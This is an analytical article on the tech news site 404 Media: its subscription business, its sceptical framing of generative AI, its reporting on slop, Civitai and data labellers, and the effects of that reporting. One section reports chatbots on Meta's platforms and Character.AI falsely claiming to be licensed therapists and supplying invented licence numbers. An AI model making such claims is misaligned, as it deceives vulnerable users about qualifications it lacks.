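# 404 Media's Editorial Stance on Generative AI and How It Is Received

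## Who owns 404 Media, how it earns money, and what AI does to its business

404 Media is a technology news site that four journalists own and run. Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox launched it on 22 August 2023, a few months after Vice Media filed for bankruptcy. All four had worked at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, where Koebler was editor-in-chief. Their site covers hacking, surveillance, sex work, consumer rights and artificial intelligence. Their AI coverage is mostly about what people do with the technology now, rather than model releases or forecasts.

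Much of that reporting concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Older machine learning, such as facial recognition or search ranking, mostly identifies or sorts existing material. One of the outlet's main subjects is AI slop, low-quality AI-generated material that people publish in bulk, usually to earn money from clicks, views or sales. Slop also competes with the outlet for readers.

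### Ownership and income

404 Media's founders each put in about $1,000 for a web address, email accounts and publishing software, and lived off savings, according to the site's first-anniversary post (2024). In their launch post, they blamed the collapse of other digital publishers on venture capital, growth at any cost and high overheads. They chose instead to keep costs down and ask readers to pay.

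A basic subscription costs $10 a month or $100 a year. Advertising brings in less than subscriptions. In Marketing Brew's *How new tech publication 404 Media is pitching itself to advertisers* (2023), Koebler said that automated ads, which ad exchanges place without the publisher choosing the advertiser, made up a "very small portion" of revenue. The company also had direct deals with the PR agency Codeword and the privacy service DeleteMe. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, reported in February 2024 that 404 Media was profitable six months after launch. In November 2024, *Wired* agreed to publish two articles a month with 404 Media, and the two newsrooms later began reporting some stories together.

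404 Media is profitable but run very informally. In its subscribers' podcast *Two Year Subscriber Bonanza* (2025), Koebler said that few subscribers were leaving, then admitted that the founders didn't really know how to calculate the cancellation rate. Their parties lost money. Koebler was still mailing merchandise himself, and Maiberg was answering customer-support email. But subscriptions had paid for the lawyer who fought off a subpoena from the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, for the outlet's sources.

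The company remains small in 2026. Two regular contributors, Becky Ferreira and Matthew Gault, joined the founders at events in September, according to 404 Media's *We Are Going to Be Okay* (2026). In August, Koebler wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that the venture was "extremely working". An undated listing for advertisers, BuySellAds' *404 Media*, lists 130,000 subscribers for the daily newsletter and an average of more than 29,000 downloads for the podcast. The listing is a sales pitch, and people can get the newsletter for free, so the subscriber count is weak evidence of how many readers pay to support the site.

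### Copied stories and the email wall

AI first affected this income through copying. In December 2023 the founders noticed that other sites were republishing altered versions of their stories. They explained how this works in 404 Media's *We Need Your Email Address* (2024). A bot scrapes, or automatically copies, an article, and an article spinner rewrites it so that it can pass as new. Early spinners swapped words for synonyms, while newer ones use a language model to paraphrase. The rewritten article goes up on another site, often beside ads, and Google may list it. Readers who land on the copy never see 404 Media's request to subscribe.

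Cole spent most of a year investigating child abuse images in LAION, a dataset for training image generators, and the story then reappeared under a garbled headline on a site called Nation World News. When Cox wrote about AI plagiarism in Google News, a site that Google News indexes promptly ran a machine-written version of that story too. Some copies ranked above the originals in Google Search. Koebler tried the tools and found that one article spinner offered 1,000 versions of an article at a click, while a service called Byword turned the addresses of 404 Media stories into new articles at once. Google responded that it judges an article's quality, not whether a person or a machine produced it.

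In January 2024 the site began asking readers for an email address before they could open most articles. The founders reported that this had stopped the copying "for the moment" and gave them a way to reach readers without Google or a social network. They also wrote that within a week more people were becoming paying subscribers, though they gave no numbers and a week is a short time. They openly described the email requirement as a sales tool as well as a defence. Some readers called it manipulative. The technologist Ben Werdmuller, commenting in *We Need Your Email Address*, raised a larger concern that the open web could end if free articles only feed AI rewriting and spam blogs.

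### What ChatGPT sends back

In *The Media's Pivot to AI Is Not Real*, published by 404 Media in July 2025, Koebler described what the site had received in return. He estimated that ChatGPT had sent about 1,600 page views in nearly two years, slightly fewer than a Czech news aggregator had. Google had sent roughly 3 million visitors. Only one paying subscriber had arrived through a ChatGPT link, on 23 May 2025.

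These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The site tries to block ChatGPT from scraping it (not always successfully), so low traffic is partly to be expected, and Koebler called the comparison "neither here nor there". The subscriber count would also miss anyone who learned of the site from a chatbot and typed in the address later. In their second-anniversary post on 404 Media, the founders conceded that they cannot really tell where new subscribers come from. The essay's better evidence is research from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which suggested that OpenAI was crawling 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website. Many publishers were also losing their Google traffic as Google added AI summaries to its search results.

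The essay was aimed mainly at media executives. Business Insider had laid off 21% of its staff that May while its chief executive, Barbara Peng, announced that the company was going "all-in on AI" and wanted every employee using ChatGPT. Koebler argued that a tool that makes staff faster is not a source of income, any more than telephones or computers were. In his view, publishers that use AI to produce more articles enter a market already flooded with slop that costs almost nothing to make, and those that license their archives to AI companies come to depend on firms whose products duplicate their work. He concluded that the remaining option is to sell reporting that readers can see a person did, and to build a direct relationship with those readers.

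Koebler is not against every use of AI. On the 404 Media podcast episode *The AI Exodus Begins* (2025), he said that transcription and audio-editing software had made journalists far more efficient, and that reporters had adopted it because it helped them, not because they were told to. He also asked why Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist who writes about using AI, was not publishing noticeably more or better work. That is a poor test, since a columnist's output depends on the job as much as on the tools. The essay's argument about income also supports a narrower claim than its headline. Koebler grants that layoffs cut costs, and a publisher could stay in business for a long time on lower costs alone.

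The evidence on how such strategies have fared since is patchy. In 2026, Kate Lindsay's *Media's civil war over AI* described a split industry. The *Wall Street Journal* had profiled a *Fortune* editor, Nick Lichtenberg, who was using AI to help write seven stories a day, while the *New York Times* had let a book reviewer go after an AI tool he used lifted text from a *Guardian* review. Koebler's warning about dependence has held up better. The media newsletter The Rebooting noted that OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, three months after announcing a $1 billion deal with Disney. But human-made journalism does not guarantee growth either. The Rebooting also reported that Defector, the worker-owned site that served as a model for 404 Media, had 40,000 paying subscribers five years after its founding, but its subscription growth had stalled. Lichtenberg's story count measures only output,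 and none of these cases shows whether Business Insider gained or lost money by its plan, so the claim that it is "not going to work" is still a forecast.

### A copy of the site for $365.63

A year before that essay, Maiberg tried to find out what it would cost to replace 404 Media with AI, and he described the result on 404 Media in June 2024. He hired Mohamed Sawah, a freelancer on the marketplace Fiverr, to build an automated technology news site called Prototype.Press. The total was $365.63, which covered Sawah's $250 fee, $59.88 for a web address and a year's hosting, $42 for a plugin for the publishing software WordPress, and taxes and service fees. 404 Media already had the access key that let the site send text to ChatGPT.

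The site was ready in two days and took less than an hour of Maiberg's time. As far as he could tell, it pulled in the feeds of 404 Media, *Wired*, *Forbes*, CNET and The Verge, used ChatGPT to summarise each article, and published the summaries without credit. On 17 June it published 53 articles, while 404 Media's four founders together publish between two and six a day.

Maiberg found the prose clean and could find no factual errors, but some rewrites oddly referred to "the author", meaning Maiberg, without naming him. A rewrite of his story about people making porn with a video generator ended with a paragraph on balancing creative promise against responsible use, which the original never discussed. When his colleagues saw that the site was also taking an investigation from *Wired*, they stopped finding it funny, and he hid the site from the public.

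Maiberg drew two conclusions, and the much better supported one is that generative AI did not create this trade. The plugin had been on sale since March 2011 and had sold almost 40,000 copies, and before ChatGPT its users could connect it to a spinner. AI made the business cheaper to run and the text more readable. AJ Kohn, a search consultant, estimated that such a site might draw 500,000 clicks before Google caught it, which would bring in about $10,000 at $20 per thousand views.

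The other conclusion was that a fully automated blog will never replace an investigative outlet. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objected that the experiment tested copying, not having an AI write a news site. He is right, because Sawah built a system to summarise other people's articles, and such a system could not have produced a scoop. Maiberg more or less concedes this when he compares the site to a spinner. The experiment does measure the price, in mid-2024, of taking a newsroom's finished work.

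### Does hostility to AI pay?

All this gives 404 Media a financial stake in the subject it covers. Its business suffers when AI tools copy its stories or make them harder to find in search results. It also benefits, because readers may place more value on a site clearly run by people as AI slop spreads. Koebler, one of the founders, made this point in *Declaring platform independence*, a prediction for Nieman Lab in December 2024, which called the spread of AI across the internet a "huge opportunity" for publishers who write for human beings. The invitation to the 2026 anniversary events, 404 Media's *You're Invited*, also advertises "independent, human-made journalism". Both the harm and the benefit give 404 Media a reason to cover AI unfavourably.

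In *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with the technology critic Max Read, Camille Bromley wondered whether journalists reflexively doubt AI because they don't want it to be able to replace them. Read likened some opposition to that of the Luddites, who fought machines that threatened their living whether or not the machines worked. He added that AI companies have a financial interest too, since they raise money on the belief that a transformation is near.

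A financial interest is a reason to check a report but doesn't show that the report is false, and outsiders have checked some of the outlet's claims. Maiberg had long written that Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, was full of pornography. In December 2023, Civitai's chief executive said that under 20% of posted images were rated PG-13 or above. A University of Zurich researcher later contacted Maiberg with data covering more than 40 million images. Maiberg said on the 404 Media podcast that, by Civitai's own tags, 56% were already "not safe for work" or stronger by October 2023.

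The founders also publish things that don't help their sales pitch, such as Maiberg's finding that the $365.63 copy read well. On the same podcast, he said they had considered using AI-generated pictures in their articles but decided against it because the pictures looked bad. Ethics aside, he said, they might have used the pictures if they had worked. That sounds more like a practical decision than part of a campaign against AI.

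The reply applies less to the outlet's choice of stories and its predictions. Readers can check whether Prototype.Press copied an article, but they can't tell from 404 Media's pages alone how often AI helps a newsroom without harming anyone. One would also expect an owner's hopes to influence a forecast that AI will fail as a media business.

Because 404 Media lives on subscriptions, an AI company cannot pressure it by withdrawing a licence fee that the newsroom depends on. The owners also decide what happens to their work, which many writers cannot do. Read told Columbia Journalism Review that when he wrote about AI slop for *New York* magazine, its owner, Vox Media, would not leave his article out of its licensing deal with OpenAI, and he signed because he needed the money.

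But readers also have preferences, and people who pay for human-made journalism may not much want to read about a machine that does a reporter's job well. The founders have not entirely ruled out money from AI companies, either. Their advertising page on 404 Media promises that advertisers do not influence the journalism, but it does not bar AI companies from buying space. The newsletter Understanding AI is stricter. In *Our advertising principles*, it refuses sponsors it is likely to write about, naming Anthropic, Waymo and Nvidia. Under a similar rule, 404 Media might lose its sponsor DeleteMe, which helped pay for the September 2026 events, because DeleteMe sells protection for personal data and 404 Media has reported on the trade in such data since its first day.

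## What 404 Media reports about generative AI and how it frames it

On a year-in-review podcast recorded on 16 December 2024, 404 Media's founders explained how they choose AI stories. Koebler said they had little interest in covering every update to OpenAI's models and wanted to know how people use the models, who governs the models and where the training data comes from. Cox emphasized harm that people are suffering now. Maiberg said he didn't know whether AI would destroy the world, but he did know that it was "fucking up Google search results" and that people were using it to make nonconsensual porn.

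This coverage rule has exceptions, such as the few articles Koebler mentioned on how the technology works and where it is going. The rule also leaves a lot to the founders' judgement, because a student getting help with algebra is using AI just as much as a spammer is. Koebler granted that film studios were already using AI in ways he thought "mostly fine", but said that far more people used it for spam. Maiberg, asked about good uses, said he had looked at what people do with image generators and "it's not good". Neither had a count of these uses, and reporters who look for abuse will find plenty of it.

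Maiberg's other explanation is more convincing. He said that the founders don't hate technology, and that he would love a robot that did his chores, but that they report on bad uses because they want their work to have a positive effect. That is a sensible way to choose stories, but it makes the mix of stories a poor guide to how common bad uses are.

### Generative AI, machine learning and the founders' own tools

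Koebler also wants people to be specific about which AI they mean. Shortly before he left Vice, its chief executive, Nancy Dubuc, asked him to give the board a presentation on AI, but she lost her job before he could give it. He used the first slide to point out that generative AI is only one kind of AI, and the next to list others: facial recognition, self-driving cars, disease diagnosis, worker surveillance and phone cameras that invent detail in photographs of the moon. On the podcast he said that these systems had plainly changed the world already, but that it was still an open question what generative tools would do. The distinction matters in arguments about whether AI "works" because a good diagnostic system is not evidence that a chatbot is reliable.

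The founders had more trouble applying it to their own tools. Koebler uses the transcription service Otter for his interviews, then checks the transcripts against the recordings. At Vice, reporters used to set aside a day or two to transcribe the interviews for a single feature. He said Google Translate had also become good enough to change how they report. Cole wondered whether transcription counted as AI at all, and Koebler replied that people could disagree about where the line was. Cole had recently used Google Lens to find a shirt, and Cox was photographing his meals to estimate their nutritional content.

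### AI slop and the people who profit from it

The outlet's best-known AI subject started as a joke. In late 2023 and 2024, Koebler kept showing people AI-generated Facebook pictures of Jesus made out of shrimp. On 404 Media's live podcast *How AI Is Destroying the Internet* (2026), the journalist Dexter Thomas recalled that "Shrimp Jesus" had made them all laugh. Some months later, during the Los Angeles fires, Thomas saw realistic fake videos of firefighters rescuing bear cubs. He messaged the creator, a Russian with no connection to the city. When interest in the fires faded, the creator tried a video about Gaza, which flopped, and later went back to cute animals.

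Koebler said on the same podcast that many people who make slop mainly want advertising money and aren't especially trying to fool anyone. Much of the outlet's reporting has examined how people make that money. In 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools*, the reporter describes seeing an Instagram video that promised easy riches and trying the spam tools firsthand.

"AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms That Control Reality", a 404 Media essay, borrows a term from computing, where a brute force attack means trying one password after another until something works. The comparison suits people who post in enormous volume and wait for a recommendation algorithm to pick something up. It is less apt in that platforms pay posters, while the target of an attack doesn't normally pay the attacker. Koebler acknowledges these payments in a November 2025 story listed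 on 404 Media's *AI Slop* page, where he blames foreign accounts that post about American politics entirely on the platforms' payment schemes.

The fullest account of the business is 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, which Koebler published on 30 July 2026. It started with a lawsuit that a lawyer, Rob Freund, had posted about on X. The supplement maker Humann was suing a competitor, Ambrosia Brands, over TikTok videos in which AI-generated "doctors" promoted Ambrosia's Rosabella supplements.

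Koebler then went through YouTube tutorials by Harry Chang, a New Zealander who makes such videos for a commission on sales. Chang explained how he copied another account's script about cleaning the liver and had two AI-generated Black women perform it. He chose a voice from a list that included "Sad Black Woman in Car". The video got 1.3 million views, and Chang said it earned him $67,420.

Rosabella had told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products. Koebler found trademark filings that named Luca Washenko, a coach to the video makers, as the company's cofounder. He also found a job advertisement for an editor to produce ten AI videos a day. In one recording, Washenko gives Chang a Rolex on stage.

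This is strong evidence that the company and the video makers worked closely together, but it doesn't settle the lawsuit. Ambrosia argues that Humann has not shown that it induced anyone to make the videos, and Koebler wrote that it was unclear whether the practice was illegal. The headline is harsher than Koebler's wording. It uses the terms "slop factory" and "shills" and mentions a recall by the US Food and Drug Administration, which was over salmonella, not the advertising.

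### Civitai and fake porn of real people

404 Media has covered AI-generated sexual abuse since it launched, including nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Maiberg has reported on Civitai for several years. The site allowed porn and models that reproduce a real person's likeness, but its rules forbade combining the two. On the 404 Media podcast in July 2025, Maiberg said Civitai's front page had always looked to him like an endless stream of adult content. He had no data to prove it, so his articles compared what a visitor would see with what the company claimed.

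In December 2023 Maiberg reported on internal discussions at OctoML, a cloud company that generated images for Civitai. OctoML's staff worried that some of the images were child pornography, and about 60% of a sample of 50,000 were explicit. Civitai's chief executive responded with a figure of under 20%, which University of Zurich data later contradicted. Maiberg thinks the real share is even higher, because some users don't tag their uploads properly. According to the researchers' graph, adult content made up roughly 90% of the site by the end of 2024. The resulting headline, that Civitai "is mostly porn despite claiming otherwise", is blunt but accurate.

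The figures are less informative about abuse, because an adult-content tag doesn't record whether the person in the picture agreed to it. A more relevant figure is the more than 50,000 models of real people that disappeared after Civitai banned such models in May 2025. Maiberg concluded that tens of thousands of people had had models made of them. There must be fewer people than models, though, because some celebrities have several.

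Maiberg then looked for the deleted models. Civitai users had been copying them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, and had built a website that matched each old link to its new copy. Using the Zurich researcher's list of links, he found at least 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, which had not answered his questions by the time of the podcast. The headline described the models as "non consensual". Maiberg said he knew people had used them to make nonconsensual porn, but the count of 5,000 models does not show how many fake images each one produced.

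### The people who train the models

In its labour stories, 404 Media often reveals that people are doing work that companies present as automatic. In September 2026, for instance, it reported that Meta was testing "AI agent" phone calls that were actually made by people in a call centre.

Koebler's *‘A.I. Is African Intelligence’*, published in March 2026, covers Kenyan data labellers, who tag, rank or write the examples from which AI models learn. In Nairobi, he interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had already published an account of his own work. Asia had borrowed about $17,000 for his child's cancer treatment and taken a job with Sama, a contractor for Meta, at around $240 a month. In a later job he tagged porn frame by frame, eight hours a day for eight months, then worked a second shift sexting with lonely people while posing as an AI companion. He told Koebler that the work left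 him with insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The headline quotes Asia, who is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which had 870 members in January.

Koebler also spoke to Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer who has sued Meta over the treatment of such workers, and reported from an association event. Asia supplied the details of pay and hours, and the article includes no reply from Sama. Asia did not know which company ran the companion service. In 404 Media's podcast episode *The Disappearing DOGE Depositions* (2026), which also covered the story, Cox asked whether Asia had been training a chatbot or just pretending to be one, and Koebler said it was hard to know.

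The article's conclusion is much broader. Koebler attributes a view of the industry to the workers and their lawyers, then adopts it himself in the next sentence, calling AI "an extractive technology that relies on the brutal labor of underpaid workers". A few interviews in Nairobi are good evidence that such jobs exist and can do serious damage, but not of how typical they are of AI training as a whole.

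Cox's reporting on OpenAI draws on more documents. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Cox saw the instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts, which he did not quote, to protect his source. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that it first filters conversations for personal information, and acknowledged that the filter can miss things. Cox called this a "major privacy risk", and the prompts he saw and OpenAI's admission support that judgement.

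The article included a request for other prompt reviewers to get in touch. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) followed eight days later, with new internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One document contained instructions for reviewers not to use AI for their work, even Grammarly, and not to trust AI detectors. A contractor shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, confirmed that it removes people when it finds they have used AI on a task.

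There is therefore good evidence for the firings, but their number is unclear. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Cox also mentioned model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text, but he offered no evidence that these contractors had made ChatGPT worse.

### Does job-loss research miss what AI does to the internet?

Koebler made his most ambitious claim about work in *AI Job Loss Research Ignores How AI Is Utterly Destroying the Internet*, which 404 Media published on 17 March 2026. He was responding to a paper from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Its researchers matched what people use Claude for to the tasks that make up different jobs, and added estimates of what AI could do in theory. Koebler objected that this method leaves out porn and slop, which he considers among the most common uses of AI, and therefore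 the people who lose work because of them.

He explained the mechanism more fully on 404 Media's podcast that week. A small clothes shop now competes with AI-generated T-shirts in search results and on social media. No AI can run the shop, but the shop may still close because customers no longer find it. He thinks the same thing is happening to writers, YouTubers and restaurants.

This criticism of the method is right. A study of which tasks AI can do will not detect a shop that fails for lack of visitors. Measures of workers' productivity and firms' adoption of AI, both reviewed by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, would probably miss it too. Ordinary employment figures would include the lost jobs but not show why they were lost. The sociologist Antonio Casilli separately objects to using chatbot data. He points out in *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI* that someone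 who asks Claude to translate a text need not be a translator, so prompts are an unreliable guide to occupations.

On the podcast, Koebler called these reports "made up", but his article quotes Anthropic's researchers explaining that they combine theoretical estimates with data on real use, so the complaint applies to only half of their method. He also said that slop, spam, scams and porn are the biggest use of AI, but gave no figure for total use. His main support is Maiberg's early analysis of a list of the top 50 AI services, on which Civitai ranked about seventh. That ranking shows that porn services are popular, but not what share of all AI use they account for. Koebler concedes that people may use Claude itself mostly for conventional work, and that the job losses are hard to measure.

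Koebler also said on 404 Media's year-in-review podcast that the advertising model for online media had collapsed "a few years ago" and had led to Vice's bankruptcy. That collapse came too early for AI slop to be a likely cause. And some of the money that people lose to slop goes to other people. Washenko boasted that Rosabella had paid its video makers more than $400,000 in a month. Koebler has identified a plausible way for AI to destroy jobs, and economists should try to measure it, but "utterly destroying the internet" goes well beyond his evidence.

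### Tone, ridicule and verdicts

The writing is informal and often in the first person. Koebler, for example, tells readers that his Uber driver in Nairobi was a data labeller too. 404 Media's journalists swear a lot, especially on the podcast, and regularly mock AI companies. One headline reads "OpenAI, Mass Scraper of Copyrighted Work, Claims Copyright Over Subreddit's Logo". Another, from July 2025, is "The Real Future of AI Is Ordering Mid Chicken at Bojangles".

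The jokes often contain an argument. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025) highlighted a passage in which Koebler argued that if OpenAI may legally train on whatever it wants, it can't easily object when competitors use common machine-learning methods to build their own models. Cox is the most restrained of the four and described himself on the 2024 podcast as a "middle of the road journalist". Even so, he wrote in his story about the fired contractors that there is "obviously a great irony" in it.

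The verdicts in headlines are a bigger problem than the jokes. Koebler's March 2026 article, *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood*, covers the end of OpenAI's video generator and of Disney's plan to show Sora videos on its streaming service. Under the headline, 404 Media claims that when you serve slop on a product people pay for, "no one wants it". But Koebler reports that Disney never got as far as letting people make anything with its characters, so its subscribers had no chance to reject the videos.

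Other accounts also describe the decision differently. Inverse, citing Reuters, reported that Disney learned of the shutdown from OpenAI half an hour after a meeting about the deal. The Ankler attributed Sora's end to costs of $15 million a day, falling user retention and the lack of a real business model. The falling retention does suggest that people tired of the app. Koebler's wider point that other Hollywood AI projects have flopped also has some support. A newspaper column carried by ArcaMax noted that an AI-generated romantic comedy from the TV maker TCL had drawn only 10,000 YouTube views in a year. None of this shows that AI won't change Hollywood. As Koebler said in 2024, filmmakers were already using it for effects that audiences liked.

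404 Media ran a headline with a similar weakness in September 2026. The site claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft admit language models are "Built on Theft", but the quotation under the headline contains only a prediction that millions of people "will soon consider" the use of their work to be theft.

404 Media doesn't always use labels to separate opinion from reporting. Its list of slop stories puts both the TikTok Shop investigation and the job-loss essay under "AI", so readers have to rely on the wording. In the essay, Koebler marks his main claim with "I believe". In the investigation, readers could look up the trademark filings and job advertisement, but Koebler's description of Rosabella as a "content hustle" is his interpretation of them.

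### What the headlines are about

Generative AI takes up less of 404 Media's coverage than readers might expect from the site's reputation. The headlines on three archive pages, 12 per page, divide by subject as follows.

| Main subject of the headline | 8–13 August 2025 | 3–9 March 2026 | 26 November–2 December 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Other AI, or kind unclear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
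| Surveillance, privacy and hacking | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Other government and law | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Science | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The site's own events and offers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Other or unclear | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

404 Media's August page has one headline on generative AI, about voice actors and the "Faustian bargain" of lending their talents to it. The March page has five, including one about AI translations that added false statements to Wikipedia. The most recent page has one, about a Brooklyn "answer to AI slop", and two about the Apple Watch's ability to record conversations. None of the seven AI headlines announces a new model, which fits the coverage rule, and six refer to some harm, nuisance or doubtful bargain.

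The sample is a tiny part of the archive, which ran to 209 pages, or roughly 2,500 items, in December 2026. A week's news can also change the count considerably. The 404 Media page for 13 to 19 August 2025 has only one headline plainly about AI, compared with three for the days just before. Some headlines could also go in another row. For example, the December page includes one about a loaded gun left in a Waymo self-driving car, but the story is about the gun.

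Headlines and categories alone don't show everything a story covers or how it is argued. "Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway", from September 2026, could introduce a sympathetic article or a scornful one. The site files Cox's investigation of Project Lily under privacy, although the article is also one of the site's most detailed reports on how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

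## Who praises the coverage and what it has changed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, gave 404 Media one of its annual awards in 2024 for "incisive investigative reports, deep-dive features, blogs, and scoops". The foundation campaigns on surveillance and privacy, which 404 Media also covers extensively, so the award wasn't specifically for its AI reporting. In February 2024, the *Financial Times* praised 404 Media's "eye-catching range of stories about the tech sector" in an article about media startups launching while older companies cut jobs.

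Journalists who admire the site often admire its business as much as its articles. In On the Media's *Not an Internet Error* (2024), from the New York public radio station WNYC, the host Micah Loewinger called 404 Media "especially industrious" and said it was great to see talented journalists "set free from a burning business model". WNYC had also had layoffs. Loewinger credited the founders with "great impact" too, but he was responding to Cole's account of what their stories had achieved.

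### Readers who already agree

The warmest praise comes from people who share the founders' view of the AI industry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, host a podcast that mocks exaggerated claims about AI. Cole was a guest on their episode *Newsrooms Pivot to Bullshit* (Bender and Hanna, 2024). Hanna introduced her as "newsroom skeptic-in-chief", said the podcast used her work nearly every week and thanked her for "fighting the good fight". Bender told listeners to subscribe to 404 Media.

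Cole returned the invitation in March 2026. On *The Marketing Tricks of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Hanna counted 12 citations of 404 Media in the notes to the pair's book, *The AI Con*, and told the outlet "we really, really rely on your reporting". Cole admired their motto, "ridicule as praxis", and said the subtext of all 404 Media's stories was that people are pushing back.

The reporters interview as experts the critics who cite their work as evidence. An exchange from the 2024 episode shows the risk of this. Cole said automatic transcription was the only AI that helped her at work. Bender replied that transcription isn't AI but an application of machine learning, and Cole joked that she then had no use for AI at all. Bender had a sensible reason for treating transcription differently, since a person can check a transcript against the recording. But if the definition of AI excludes useful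 tools, no example can show that AI is useful.

The allies don't always use the same words, either. Hanna objects to calling Flock, a company whose cameras read licence plates, "AI enabled", because the phrase hides what the cameras do. 404 Media's founders call Flock a "nationwide AI-enabled camera network" in their August 2025 anniversary post.

In the blog post *404 Media podcast on generative AI and epistemology*, Spencer Greenhalgh, a researcher and "big fan" of the outlet, praised Koebler's comments on AI-generated history videos. Koebler had said that the best human-made channels set one scholar's dating of a ruin against another's objections, while the AI videos did not and cited no sources. Greenhalgh thought that setting out such disagreements was exactly how academic work operates, though he added that traditional sources can hide their reasoning too. Werdmuller called 404 Media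 "a new shining light in technology journalism", mainly because its founders had made a business work on so little money. He has also had reservations about a story it ran about SpongeBob.

Simon Willison's praise is more informative because he has a different outlook. He is a programmer who builds software with language models and writes about how to use them. In *5th August 2024*, Willison (2024) was not at all surprised that Nvidia had scraped videos without a licence and showed little interest in the scandal, but he still found the leaked details in Cole's article a "fascinating insight into what model training teams care about".

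### Therapist chatbots

The founders' anniversary post lists ten results of their reporting in the site's second year. Eight involve generative AI, a far higher share than among the site's headlines. The founders often word these results carefully. For example, they write that Nvidia "was sued after we revealed" its scraping, which gives the order of events without claiming that the reporting caused the lawsuit.

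The best-documented result followed Cole's 29 April 2025 report that Instagram chatbots, made by users with Meta's AI Studio, were posing as licensed therapists. One gave her a licence number and claimed to have a doctorate and ten years of experience.

On 6 June, four Democratic senators wrote to Meta about it. 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists* quotes their letter, which names the outlet and says Senate staff "independently replicated many of these journalists' results". Senator Cory Booker's office confirmed the letter and described Cole's test, though its press release credits only "recent news reports". The senators also drew on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into Meta chatbots that held sexual conversations with children.

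Four days later, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other groups asked regulators in every state to investigate. The federation's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) reprints Cole's conversation at length, then describes the groups' own tests. A Meta chatbot claimed to be licensed in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 more jurisdictions. It offered a "secure link" to its credentials, but the page didn't exist. The groups found similar behaviour on Character.AI, another company's service, where the most popular therapist character had 46 million interactions.

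Two groups repeated Cole's test and got much the same result, which is strong confirmation for a news story. The changes at Meta are less impressive. When Cole tried the chatbots again in June, some that used to supply licence numbers refused, and one said its provisional licence had expired. A "Mafia CEO" character gave the same stock denial when she asked whether it was a licensed therapist, which suggests that Meta had blocked a phrase. A therapist chatbot Cole had made herself still sent a licence number. Meta did not comment on the record, so its reasons can only be inferred from the dates.

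Letters from senators are also fairly common. That August, a bipartisan group wrote to Meta about its chatbots after stories by Reuters (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). Such a letter shows that a politician found a story credible and useful, but it doesn't commit anyone to act.

### The lawsuits against Nvidia

On 5 August 2024, Cole published leaked Nvidia messages describing how staff downloaded enormous numbers of YouTube videos to train a model called Cosmos. Nine days later David Millette, a YouTuber, sued the company. Cole told On the Media that her story had "resulted directly" in the lawsuit.

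That is roughly right, but Millette had already sued OpenAI and Google's parent company on 2 August, three days before Cole's article (Black, 2024, *Nvidia Slapped With Class Action by YouTube Creators*). He was looking for AI companies to sue over YouTube videos, and Cole's story gave him another. His lawyers also seem to have worked from second-hand accounts. *Class Action Complaint* (Millette, 2024) cites Engadget, Computerworld, Firstpost and Tom's Hardware, which had all written up the leak, but not 404 Media.

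The founders also left out how the case ended. Millette dropped it in March 2025, according to Law360's *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping* (2025), five months before the anniversary post listed it as a success.

In a stronger example, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions and two golf channels sued Nvidia on 26 November 2025 under a law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. In Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), their lawyers state that every image in the filing comes from Cole's article, including screenshots of Nvidia's internal Slack channel. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) also noted that the complaint relied on the article. Plaintiffs normally have to sue before they can demand a company's internal messages, so the article was a real help to them.

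The plaintiffs could still lose, even if the court accepts every fact in Cole's article. MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026) reported that Nvidia was asking the court in May 2026 to dismiss the amended claims. Nvidia argued that anyone with an internet connection could already watch the videos, and that YouTube's measures were not access controls in the legal sense.

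### Meta and the nudify ads

The evidence is more mixed for Meta's lawsuit against the maker of CrushAI, a nudify app also known as Crushmate. A reader tipped off 404 Media about the app's adverts in September 2024. 404 Media's *Senator Pushes Zuckerberg on "Perverse Abuse" of Nudify Ads* acknowledges that Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher at Cornell Tech, was the first to track the share of the app's visitors who came from Meta's platforms, which was 90%. In January 2025 the outlet reported his findings along with its own.

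In February Senator Dick Durbin wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how this had happened. The letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee has published, cites the 404 Media article. Quartz reported that Durbin also relied on Mantzarlis's count of at least 8,010 adverts in two weeks.

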